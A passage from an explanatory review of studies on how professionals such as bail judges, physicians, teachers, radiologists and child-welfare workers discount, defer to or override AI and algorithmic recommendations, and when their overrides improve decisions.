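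However, this protection was smaller in the 2023 experiment. The AI's agreement was worth 1.22 points to a US doctor in 2020, whichever dose she chose, and 0.42 points in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. In both experiments, the hospital already used the AI routinely, so the results can't show whether a doctor is legally safer with or without it.

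### Recommendations as cover for bail judges

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found signs of the same incentive in real decisions. Court officers in Kentucky used a points checklist to classify defendants as having a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being rearrested, and could tell the judge the result. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the checklist stayed the same. If recommendations affected judges only by informing them, this one should not have changed the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level.

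Albright analysed about 131,000 cases and found that release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation alone made release without money bail 30% to 40% more common among defendants just below the high-risk threshold. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could easily have recognised them as low-risk without a checklist.

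Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of reoffending or missing court if released, and the judge would then receive 10 units of blame. Her expected blame from releasing him is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If she demands money bail, there is a 60% chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, for which she would receive 2 units of blame. Her expected blame is then only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so she demands bail. If a recommendation to release him lets her share the blame with the legislature, and halves hers to 5 units, her expected blame from release falls to 0.2 × 5 = 1, so she releases him even though her prediction hasn't changed.

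The data fit this account but don't prove it, because nobody measured how much blame the judges expected. Some judges may have followed the recommendation to save effort, since they had to give a reason for overriding it, though a couple of words would do. Others may have followed it because they thought the legislature had the right to set bail policy, which would be a judgement about legitimacy.

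### Too little use and too much deference in one workplace

Concern for her reputation can discourage a professional from consulting AI, while fear of liability encourages her to agree with it once its advice is on record. A doctor might avoid an optional chatbot because colleagues would see her using it, yet accept doubtful alarms from an imaging tool because a lawyer could later find them in the patient's file. Her manager would see her underuse one tool and defer too much to the other, but could not tell from either how accurate she thinks the tools are. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which measured both pressures on the same people.

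This also means that monitoring could make doctors rely on the AI less or more, depending on what is recorded. A report showing how often each doctor changes her mind to match the AI could reduce reliance, as it did with Almog's freelancers, while a log of every alarm a doctor dismissed could increase it.

Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues found both kinds of worry in 16 interviews across medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One interviewee from law said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Another said judges may hesitate to rely on AI because a wrong decision could hurt them if they later run for office. Albright found the reverse, perhaps because Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature and gave judges someone else to blame.

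Organisations often leave it unclear who is responsible when AI advice is wrong. An interviewee from the public sector said it could be the software company, the health system that bought the tool or the doctor. Another, from medicine, pointed out that clinicians carry malpractice insurance and asked, "Do the algorithms?" This interviewee didn't want instructions from a tool unless someone else accepted the liability. Some suppliers promise to compensate law firms for losses that their chatbots cause, but the lawyer still answers to the client for any mistake.

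Professionals also need to explain their decisions. The lawyer complained that nobody can cross-examine a risk score, and this is also a problem for anyone who has relied on one. If an unexplained score turns out wrong, a judge who followed it can say only that she did so, whereas a probation officer who made a wrong prediction can at least describe the reasoning behind it.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common these worries are, particularly as only two were about law and some of the interviewees were researchers who had worked with professionals. The interviews do suggest that personal risk doesn't always stop professionals from using AI. Lawyers use it to search through case documents, even though missing a document could have serious legal consequences, because it saves a lot of time and makes their services cheaper. The doctors seldom used similar tools to search patients' histories.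 They too mentioned liability, but they also doubted that the tools were safe or added much to the methods they already had.

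## Whether AI advice is discounted when its accuracy is equal

Researchers can use an identical-advice experiment to separate some of the possible reasons a doctor ignores an AI tool, which they can't do from a usage record. They give two groups the same advice with the same stated accuracy, but tell one group that it comes from AI and the other that it comes from another source. Because both groups see the same accuracy figures, any difference in how they respond is a label effect.

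Experiments are harder to interpret when the AI and human advice differ. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, then showed them an estimate from either ChatGPT or other students. Participants relied more on ChatGPT's estimates, but those were also better, so the result doesn't show how participants would have treated the same estimates if they had been attributed to a different source.

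Giving people identical advice under different labels has a limitation too, because the label can change what they believe about details the researcher left out. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of an imaginary country. When researchers describe it as a democracy, people also change their beliefs about where it is. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a result comes from AI may change how much she trusts the accuracy figures printed next to it. The experiment then rules out stated accuracy as the cause of any discounting, but the doctor may still discount the advice because she believes it is less accurate.

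In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) labeled human-written headlines as AI-generated. Readers rated them as slightly less accurate than unlabeled ones, apparently because they assumed that AI had done all the work.

### The Danish physician experiment

In *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (2026), Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich tested for a label effect among professionals doing a familiar task. In late 2025 they surveyed 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. The invitation described a questionnaire about treating infections and didn't mention AI, so it probably didn't attract physicians with unusually strong opinions about AI.

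Each physician read six short descriptions of women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of a bacterial infection, and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. The physician then saw a test result, which the researchers had made positive or negative at random, and answered again.

For 193 physicians, the result came from a urine dipstick, a quick test they routinely use to check for signs of white blood cells. For the other 179, it came from an imaginary AI tool that predicted the laboratory's finding from the patient's medical records and dipstick result. The researchers asked these physicians to assume that the tool was clinically approved.

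Both groups read that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. Sensitivity is the share of infected patients who test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected patients who test negative.

| | Dipstick | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the estimated probability | 18.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Cases in which the physician didn't change her estimate | 6.4% | 17.3% |
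| Cases in which she changed it by less than 3 points | 17.9% | 36.3% |
| Physicians who changed it by less than 3 points in most cases | 6.7% | 34.1% |

The physicians moved 18.48 points for the dipstick but 7.63 points (41%) less for the AI tool. The registered plan, *AI adoption in primary care* (2025), listed average movement as a main outcome, so the researchers didn't choose it after seeing the results. The plan didn't include the three-point cut-off for ignoring the test, but the difference between 34.1% and 6.7% is too large to depend on the exact cut-off.

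### The physicians' reasons

After the six cases, the physicians wrote down what they had considered when deciding whether to use the result. Those who mentioned the AI tool's accuracy, or the extra data it drew on, were more likely to have used it. Those who expressed scepticism about the tool or about AI in general, or complained that they couldn't see how the tool worked, were less likely to have used it. One sceptic wrote "I don't trust AI yet", and another called the tool "not a real tool but a computer program".

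Physicians who had used the AI tool agreed more strongly than those who had ignored it that its data were informative and that it analysed them well. The two groups didn't differ clearly in how well they thought they understood it. Physicians can evidently use a tool they don't understand if they think it works, so the complaints about hidden reasoning may have been mostly doubts about accuracy. Because the questions came afterwards, the physicians might also have been justifying choices they had already made.

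None of them mentioned liability. Denmark compensates injured patients without blaming individual professionals, and malpractice suits are very rare there. The physicians also answered a survey about imaginary patients, with no colleagues watching. A large label effect can therefore arise where using AI carries little or no legal or social risk for the professional, although such risks may increase the effect elsewhere.

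The physicians who ignored the tool were similar to the rest in age, gender, use of generative AI, and several measures of how well they prescribed antibiotics. Their clinics held more consultations by telephone and used microscopes less, which may indicate a general reluctance to adopt technology. However, Huang and colleagues compared 25 characteristics, so some differences could have appeared by chance.

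### How far the estimates should have moved

Bayes' rule gives the correct change in a probability when the test's accuracy is known. Suppose a physician thinks that a patient has a 50% chance of infection. Out of 200 such patients, 100 are infected and 100 aren't. With 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the test results would be:

| | Infected | Not infected | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
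| Positive result | 80 | 40 | 80 ÷ 120 = 66.7% |
| Negative result | 20 | 60 | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |

She should therefore move up by 16.7 points after a positive result and down by 25 points after a negative one. The negative result is stronger evidence because the test misses few infections but gives many false alarms.

For other starting points, it is easier to work with odds, meaning the probability of infection divided by the probability of no infection:

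odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which infected patients get a given result divided by the rate at which uninfected patients get it. It is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 for a positive result and 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3 for a negative one. A physician who starts with a 20% probability of infection has odds of 1 to 4. A positive result raises the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%, and a negative result lowers them to 1 to 12, or about 8%.

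Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly the physicians responded to each kind of result, on a scale where 1 matches Bayes' rule and 0 means no response. For the dipstick, the figures were 1.07 for positive results and 1.12 for negative ones. For the AI tool, they were 0.87 and 0.55. Raising the likelihood ratio to the power of these figures shows where a physician who started at 50% would typically have ended up:

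| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 66.7% | 25.0% |
| Dipstick | 67.7% | 22.6% |
| AI tool, all physicians | 64.6% | 35.3% |
| AI tool, excluding physicians who ignored it | 70.5% | 30.0% |

The physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI tool, they moved their estimates about 15 points in either direction, as if positive and negative results were equally strong evidence. Most of the shortfall came from negative results. Excluding the physicians who ignored the tool removes the shortfall for positive results, but only part of the shortfall for negative ones.

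Huang and colleagues attribute this to training. Medical schools teach that a negative result from a highly sensitive test helps rule out a disease, and Danish physicians learn this rule specifically for the dipstick. With the AI tool, they had to work this out from two percentages, and most apparently didn't.

Another possible explanation is that people tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. This would make their responses to positive and negative results more alike. Huang and colleagues reject this explanation because the dipstick results were exactly as strong and the physicians didn't make the mistake with them. But training may have corrected the tendency only for the dipstick.

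Under either explanation, this part of the label effect has little to do with AI. A new blood test with the same sensitivity and specificity might have confused the physicians just as much. The experiment compared a familiar test with an unfamiliar AI tool, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of unfamiliarity.

### More antibiotics after a negative result

The neglect of negative results also affected treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics before seeing the test result dropped the plan in about 40% of cases after a negative dipstick. They were 15 percentage points less likely to drop it after a negative AI result. Positive results made physicians start prescribing about equally often, whether the result was labeled as dipstick or AI.

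Overall, physicians prescribed antibiotics about 31% more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The patients were imaginary, so we can't tell which prescriptions were mistakes. But if the tool was as accurate as the researchers said, physicians who discounted it probably prescribed more antibiotics to women who didn't need them. Unnecessary use also harms other people by helping bacteria become resistant.

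### Whether the physicians had good reason to doubt the figures

A physician might have responded less to the AI tool because she didn't fully believe its stated accuracy. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the figures are right. She gives the other 40% to the possibility that the tool is uninformative and comes out positive half the time, whether or not the patient is infected. She would then expect a positive result in

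- 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of infected patients
- 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 50% = 44% of uninfected patients

If she starts at 50%, a positive result raises her estimate to 68 ÷ (68 + 44) = 60.7%, and a negative one lowers it to 32 ÷ (32 + 56) = 36.4%. Her estimate moves by an average of 12.2 points, compared with 20.8 for a physician who believes the figures. That is about 42% less, almost the same as the reduction in Denmark, even though she reasoned correctly and has nothing against AI.

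Doubt on this scale is understandable. The physicians could check the dipstick's figures against years of experience, but the AI tool was hypothetical, so they had never used it. Real tools can also disappoint, as managers at a US hospital found when they tried five after reading impressive accuracy reports. Participants may also be suspicious of experiments in general. People often revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, and Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in belief revision and participant skepticism*, consider whether this is because participants don't entirely trust what the experimenter tells them.

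Huang and colleagues argue that the physicians hadn't simply misunderstood the figures or taken the AI tool to be poor. Before the experiment, all the physicians estimated the dipstick's accuracy. Their average estimates were about 76% for sensitivity and 50% for specificity, both slightly below the figures in the experiment. Even the 94 physicians who had underestimated both figures moved 5.5 points less for the AI tool than for the dipstick. So it's unlikely that the dipstick had an advantage because physicians thought it was better than stated. The researchers never asked how accurate the physicians thought the AI tool really was, so these results don't address doubts about it.

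The physicians also changed their judgments more when the stated accuracy was higher, in a later part of the experiment where everyone saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some had an AI tool with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and others had one with 80% and 60%. But those with the more accurate AI tool also had a more accurate dipstick, which could explain the difference by itself. In any case, a physician who only partly believes the figures will still respond more when they are higher.

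The detailed results are better evidence against moderate doubt. The doubtful physician in the example still moves further after a negative result (13.6 points) than after a positive one (10.7 points), but the real physicians moved about equally far in both directions.

Moderate doubt also explains few of the individual physicians' responses. Those who used the AI tool responded as if it were right about 70% of the time for both infected and uninfected patients. Since 70% is the average of the 80% and 60% they had read, they seem to have believed the figures overall but overlooked the difference between them. The third of physicians who ignored the tool must have had far more serious doubts, if doubt was the reason. A physician who starts at 50% and moves by less than three points has to think there is about an 85% chance that the tool is useless, and it is hard to see how the information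 in the survey could justify that.

Some physicians who seemed to ignore the tool may have barely changed their estimates because they were already confident and it agreed with them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 US residents estimate the chance that people in photographs were over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. When the recommendation agreed with a confident first estimate, participants hardly changed it, whether or not they knew how accurate the AI was. They changed their estimates much more when it contradicted them. But the results in Denmark were random, so the tool would often have contradicted a confident physician, and far fewer physicians ignored the dipstick in the same six cases.

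People may also discount a new source more than their doubts about it justify. In theory, someone who can't tell whether a source is very accurate or not very accurate should treat it as moderately accurate. Liang (2025), in *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, found that people in a laboratory reacted less to such sources than this would imply, and that stock prices showed a similar pattern when earnings forecasts came from analysts with no track record. Those analysts were human, so the Danish physicians may have been reacting largely to the source's unfamiliarity rather than to AI itself.

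Rational doubt can therefore explain the size of the average label effect, but it poorly explains how the physicians who produced it behaved. Those who ignored the tool were either almost certain that it didn't work or unwilling to consider an AI result at all. To distinguish these two explanations, an experiment would need several more conditions, such as a new non-AI test or an AI tool with a proven record.

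The Danish result also isn't good evidence that physicians prefer human experts to AI, because the AI tool was compared with a dipstick test, not a human expert. An objection to letting anything but a person guide a diagnosis would apply to both tests. But the AI tool's work was more like the physicians' own, since it drew conclusions from a patient's history. Some physicians wrote that their clinical experience or their conversation with the patient mattered more, and they may have felt that they could do the tool's job better.

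### Counting the same evidence twice

A physician could have another good reason to respond less to the AI tool. The tool used the patient's records, including facts she had already considered, such as the patient's age and prescriptions. If its result is partly based on what she already knows, it should change her judgment less than a urine test that provides new information.

The physicians were probably not making this adjustment, because they failed to make a much easier one. In the last three cases, everyone saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. Huang and colleagues told some physicians that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added nothing. They told the others that the two results were independent, which made them much stronger evidence together. Both groups moved by almost the same amount, differing by only 0.19 points.

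Seeing the redundant dipstick also affected treatment. Physicians prescribed antibiotics about twice as often after a positive AI result and a positive dipstick as they had after the positive AI result alone, although this comparison is based on only 130 cases. More than 75% said it was important to see the dipstick separately, but fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI tool.

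Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. As a result, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average. A professional can discount AI advice too much when it is the only new evidence, yet give it too much weight when it matches something she already knows.

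### When the AI label makes no difference

Some experiments find no label effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that the author was an "expert AI model", others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

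The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Support rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). Results were almost identical with the AI label and with no label. Participants rated the messages as about equally accurate in all three conditions. They had noticed the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it.

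The experiment can't rule out a small penalty for AI. The confidence interval extends to a reduction of about 30% in the average effect under the AI label, which is still less than the 41% in Denmark. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one. Calling the AI an expert may also have reduced any penalty.

The kind of advice may explain much of the contrast with Denmark. Readers can judge the arguments in a policy message for themselves, whoever wrote it, but the value of a positive test result depends entirely on how reliable its source is. The X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues fits this explanation, because the radiologists could compare the written findings with the image. They rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not lower their accuracy.

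An AI label can also lower ratings by too little to matter. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), students rated exam questions as less relevant and less well worded when they were labelled as written by ChatGPT. But average ratings stayed between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7 whatever the label, and students rated the questions actually written by AI as more relevant than those written by a human teacher. This fits the small average aversion to AI found across hundreds of comparisons.

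### When the AI label increases deference

Labelling advice as AI-generated can even make professionals defer to it more. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a score of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair score. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair score 8 and the 5 too harsh, while others saw only one, which made the fair score 2 and the 5 too lenient. The researchers attributed the score at random to either a colleague or an AI system.

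A teacher who left a harsh score unchanged would be 3 points away from the fair score. On average, teachers ended up 1.38 points away when the harsh score was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 when it was labelled as AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the colleague label. With lenient scores, the label made no clear difference.

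The effect is small, but it is clearly a mistake, because the teachers had the right answer in front of them and still corrected the AI less. The Danish physicians, by contrast, may have had reasons to doubt the AI tool's accuracy. The effect appeared among teachers who were confident with technology, but not clearly among those who weren't. An organisation that chose its keenest users to check an AI system might therefore get less careful checks, although the differences between groups of teachers were uncertain.

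Goulas and colleagues think that strictness made the AI seem competent. In their statistical analysis, teachers' views of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect. But they also report that teachers thought the human grader was more able than the AI, even when the score was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own score, so the ratings may partly reflect that choice.

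The teachers let the AI's mistakes stand even though, on average, they disapproved of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.33. About three-quarters of the written comments that expressed reservations involved moral concerns, especially that AI can't take account of a student's circumstances, such as illness or an abusive family.

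## Whether professionals who override AI know something it does not

Professionals may reject AI advice because they know something about the case that the system doesn't, a possibility that experiments with imaginary patients leave out. A doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, and a judge may read that a defendant is homeless. Researchers call such knowledge private information. If professionals use it well, their overrides (decisions that depart from the system's recommendation) should improve results.

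### What each explanation predicts

If distrust comes from a tool's real limitations, overrides should cluster where the tool is wrong, and decisions should improve. A professional who believes that human experts are better will override when she feels confident, which helps only if her confidence is justified. One who thinks a machine should not guide the decision will override good and bad advice alike, and one who wants to avoid blame will choose whichever option is less likely to bring it. In the last two cases, there is no reason to expect overrides to identify the tool's errors better than chance.

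Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, and 15 of them would miss a court date or commit a new crime. A judge overrides the tool and detains 20 of the 100. If she picked them at random, about three of the 20 would be among the 15. If she knows something useful, she will catch more than three, and if she catches fewer, she has done worse than choosing at random.

Overrides that improve decisions are evidence that a professional has spotted real weaknesses in the tool. Overrides that make decisions worse are harder to interpret, because the professional may have sincerely believed that she had relevant information.

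### Why the results of overrides are hard to see

In practice, nobody can count how many of the 20 the judge got right, because a detained defendant can't miss a court date. Courts see the outcome only for people they release, just as lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

Researchers can't ignore defendants whose outcomes are missing because a judge detained them. If the judge detained the most dangerous people the algorithm would have released, the data won't include the algorithm's worst mistakes, and the algorithm will look safer than it is.

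*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received recommendations from an algorithm, a simple points system based on facts such as age and criminal record. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one.

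Some judges are also more lenient than others, and leniency isn't the same as poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

difference = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants

Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. A positive difference means that the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate. Court records supply the first rate, but the researchers had to estimate the second:

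1. Within a given shift and period, it was largely chance which judge a defendant came before. The judges therefore saw similar people, and differences in their results reflect their decisions.
2. The researchers took all defendants with risk scores below a certain cut-off. If one judge released everyone in this group who came before her, the misconduct rate among them is a good estimate for the whole group, including the people whom stricter judges detained.
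3. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against her misconduct rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.
4. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
5. They compared each judge with the algorithm and adjusted for chance, because some judges had heard few cases.

Extending the line is the least certain step. But at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants.

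### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although the uncertainty range is wide, from about 42% to 97%.

The judges seem to have detained people who were less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released. The researchers estimate that 14.7 of every 100 defendants would have committed misconduct if the judges had released them all. The judges released 83 of every 100, and 15.9% of those, or about 13, committed misconduct. That leaves one or two among the 17 detained, a rate of about 9%. This calculation is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% estimate would change the result a lot.

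The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Those who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, releasing white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct at more equal rates than it would have. Their performance doesn't look like luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half.

The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that the results don't simply reflect judges having other aims, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates. The law also allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results don't depend on an unusually good algorithm either, since a more sophisticated one would have outperformed about 95% of judges.

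### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and they weren't clearly more experienced. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but this was the only significant result among several characteristics tested, so it could be due to chance.

Both groups of judges also used the facts the algorithm used in much the same way. To see what else mattered, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each judge's decisions from those facts alone. The better judges outperformed their models and the worse judges did worse than theirs, apparently because private information helped the first group and misled the second.

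The worse judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts did little to predict risk. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, which was a better predictor. In a survey of 28 judges, the worse ones gave more weight to race and other demographic facts when deciding whether to require money bail, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

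The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no clear change. Angelova and colleagues think the event was fresh in the judges' minds. It may also have reminded them of the blame they could face, which Albright thinks influences bail decisions.

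The "better" group is loosely defined because it includes every judge except those the researchers were at least 90% sure had done worse than the algorithm. Still, its average misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above.

### A second opinion in two Nigerian clinics

In medicine, researchers can have a doctor examine every patient, regardless of what the first health worker decided. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues did this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025 (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Community health workers with three-year diplomas saw 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a care plan, received comments from a large language model, and could then revise the plan.

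A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. In the early weeks, an error in the record system showed the original plan first, so the researchers used only ratings from later visits. The health workers' plans did not affect any patient's treatment.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported in 95% of cases that the model helped them provide better care. The physicians saw little difference, finding fault with 64% of the original plans and nearly as many of the revised ones. Slightly fewer of the revised plans left out a necessary medicine, but tests the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

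Academic physicians who read the records of 59 patients found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the share was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had seen these patients reported a fall of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The 59 patients weren't typical, because the researchers chose cases where the clinic's physicians had found serious harm in the original plan or a large change in the revised one.

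Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic reviewers valued this more highly than the clinic's physicians did. The reviewers may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have realised from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work. The experts who judged Penda's tool favourably in Kenya were also reading written records, so they could have missed such things.

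Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on either group's opinion. The model led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infections, and only one of each was positive. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, of which 30 were negative. The model reduced unnecessary malaria testing, but the tests it added found very little disease that the health workers would have missed.

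### Telling good advice from bad

The model suggested about 3.8 changes per patient. If the health worker had followed them, 53% would have brought her plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions. The researchers' counts show how well they chose:

| Type of suggestion | Followed when it moved the plan towards the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan away |
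|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |

Overall, health workers could hardly tell good suggestions from bad. They did better on prescriptions and advice to patients than the top row implies, because that row also includes suggestions about recording symptoms and examinations. Those suggestions were mostly good, but health workers seldom followed them.

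Even so, the health workers gained little by being selective. For prescriptions, tests and advice, their choices produced 0.17 more good changes than bad ones per patient, and following every suggestion would have produced 0.15. This comparison gives trivial and vital changes equal weight and relies on the physician's judgments being right. A second language model sorted the suggestions and may have misclassified some.

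These results support both professionals' caution about AI advice and criticism of their judgement. Much of the advice was unhelpful, at least from this model, which is now old. But rejecting two-thirds of it didn't protect the health workers much, because they rejected good suggestions almost as often as bad ones. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, perhaps partly because reporting one meant extra paperwork. Similarly, the clinical officers in Kenya followed harmful advice more often than beneficial advice.

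The model gave poor advice only partly because it lacked information. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physician's notes on the patient's symptoms and examination instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

### Radiologists with information the AI lacked

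Information that only the professional has can be valuable even when professionals fail to combine it with AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues showed this with 227 radiologists and an AI model from 2019, which is primitive by today's standards. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the AI's predictions, which were based only on the X-ray, and with or without the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results.

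The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the specialists', so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

The radiologists also moved towards the AI's predictions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped radiologists who were unsure of their own diagnosis and harmed those who were confident. They also did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' assessments with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than either alone, so the radiologists had useful information but didn't weigh it correctly.

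For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI, and few to a radiologist using AI. In a later editorial, one of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the physician Eric Topol called for radiologists and AI to have separate roles. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) quoted Rajpurkar as saying, "We're stuck between distrust and dependence."

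### Child-welfare workers who caught the tool's errors

The most encouraging evidence comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible abuse or neglect decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. A software fault made some of these scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

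The workers corrected for many of the errors without knowing about the fault. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The tool also marked the highest-risk families for mandatory investigation, which workers could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all the families marked this way, but only 57% of those marked by mistake.

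Workers could have produced much the same pattern by ignoring the tool and relying on the families' records. But they evidently used it, because they investigated 71% of the highest-risk families after it was introduced, up from 58% before.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still see the correct records in the county's database and had learned the job before the tool existed. This limits what the result proves, since it is easier to notice that a tool has missed a family's history than that it has drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate records.

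The randomised trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) gives stronger evidence because it measured what happened to 4,681 children reported to a child protection agency. Teams of social workers could consult an algorithm's risk score for some families, chosen at random, but not for others. The researchers avoided the problem of missing outcomes by using hospital records, which covered all the children, including those the agency never investigated.

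Children in the group with the algorithm had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated about the same share of families. The teams didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. They seem to have used the score, which summarised the family's history, as a prompt to look harder at what had changed. They mentioned custody, siblings and recent events more often in their notes. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases.

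The teams may also have been judging something different from what the algorithm predicted. The algorithm predicted which children the agency would later remove from their homes, whereas the workers had to decide which children an investigation would help. A family might have a high score because of an old problem that the agency had already dealt with. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but the trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions by itself.

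Evidence on whether overrides reduce racial disparities is mixed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny's workers made decisions less racially biased by overriding the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change disparities. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) notes that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a low-risk score when the defendant was Black.

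### When overrides tend to help

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argued that people are usually wrong about when to depart from an algorithm's advice. The bail judges' results fit this claim, but the child welfare results suggest that this pattern isn't inevitable.

The professionals differed in how much they could learn about a case. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. The child-welfare teams had details of a new allegation that the algorithm hadn't used, and they discussed it together. They also knew the score was based on the family's past, so they could tell what it left out. The radiologists had extra information too, but they didn't account for how much of the AI's evidence they had already seen in the X-ray.

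Overrides seem most useful when a professional has relevant information that the tool lacks, knows what the tool has taken into account, and has practice making the decision without it. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an override is right, since a judge can feel sure about a defendant because of a fact that has nothing to do with risk. These conclusions come mostly from comparing very different workplaces, so other differences between them could also affect whether overrides help.

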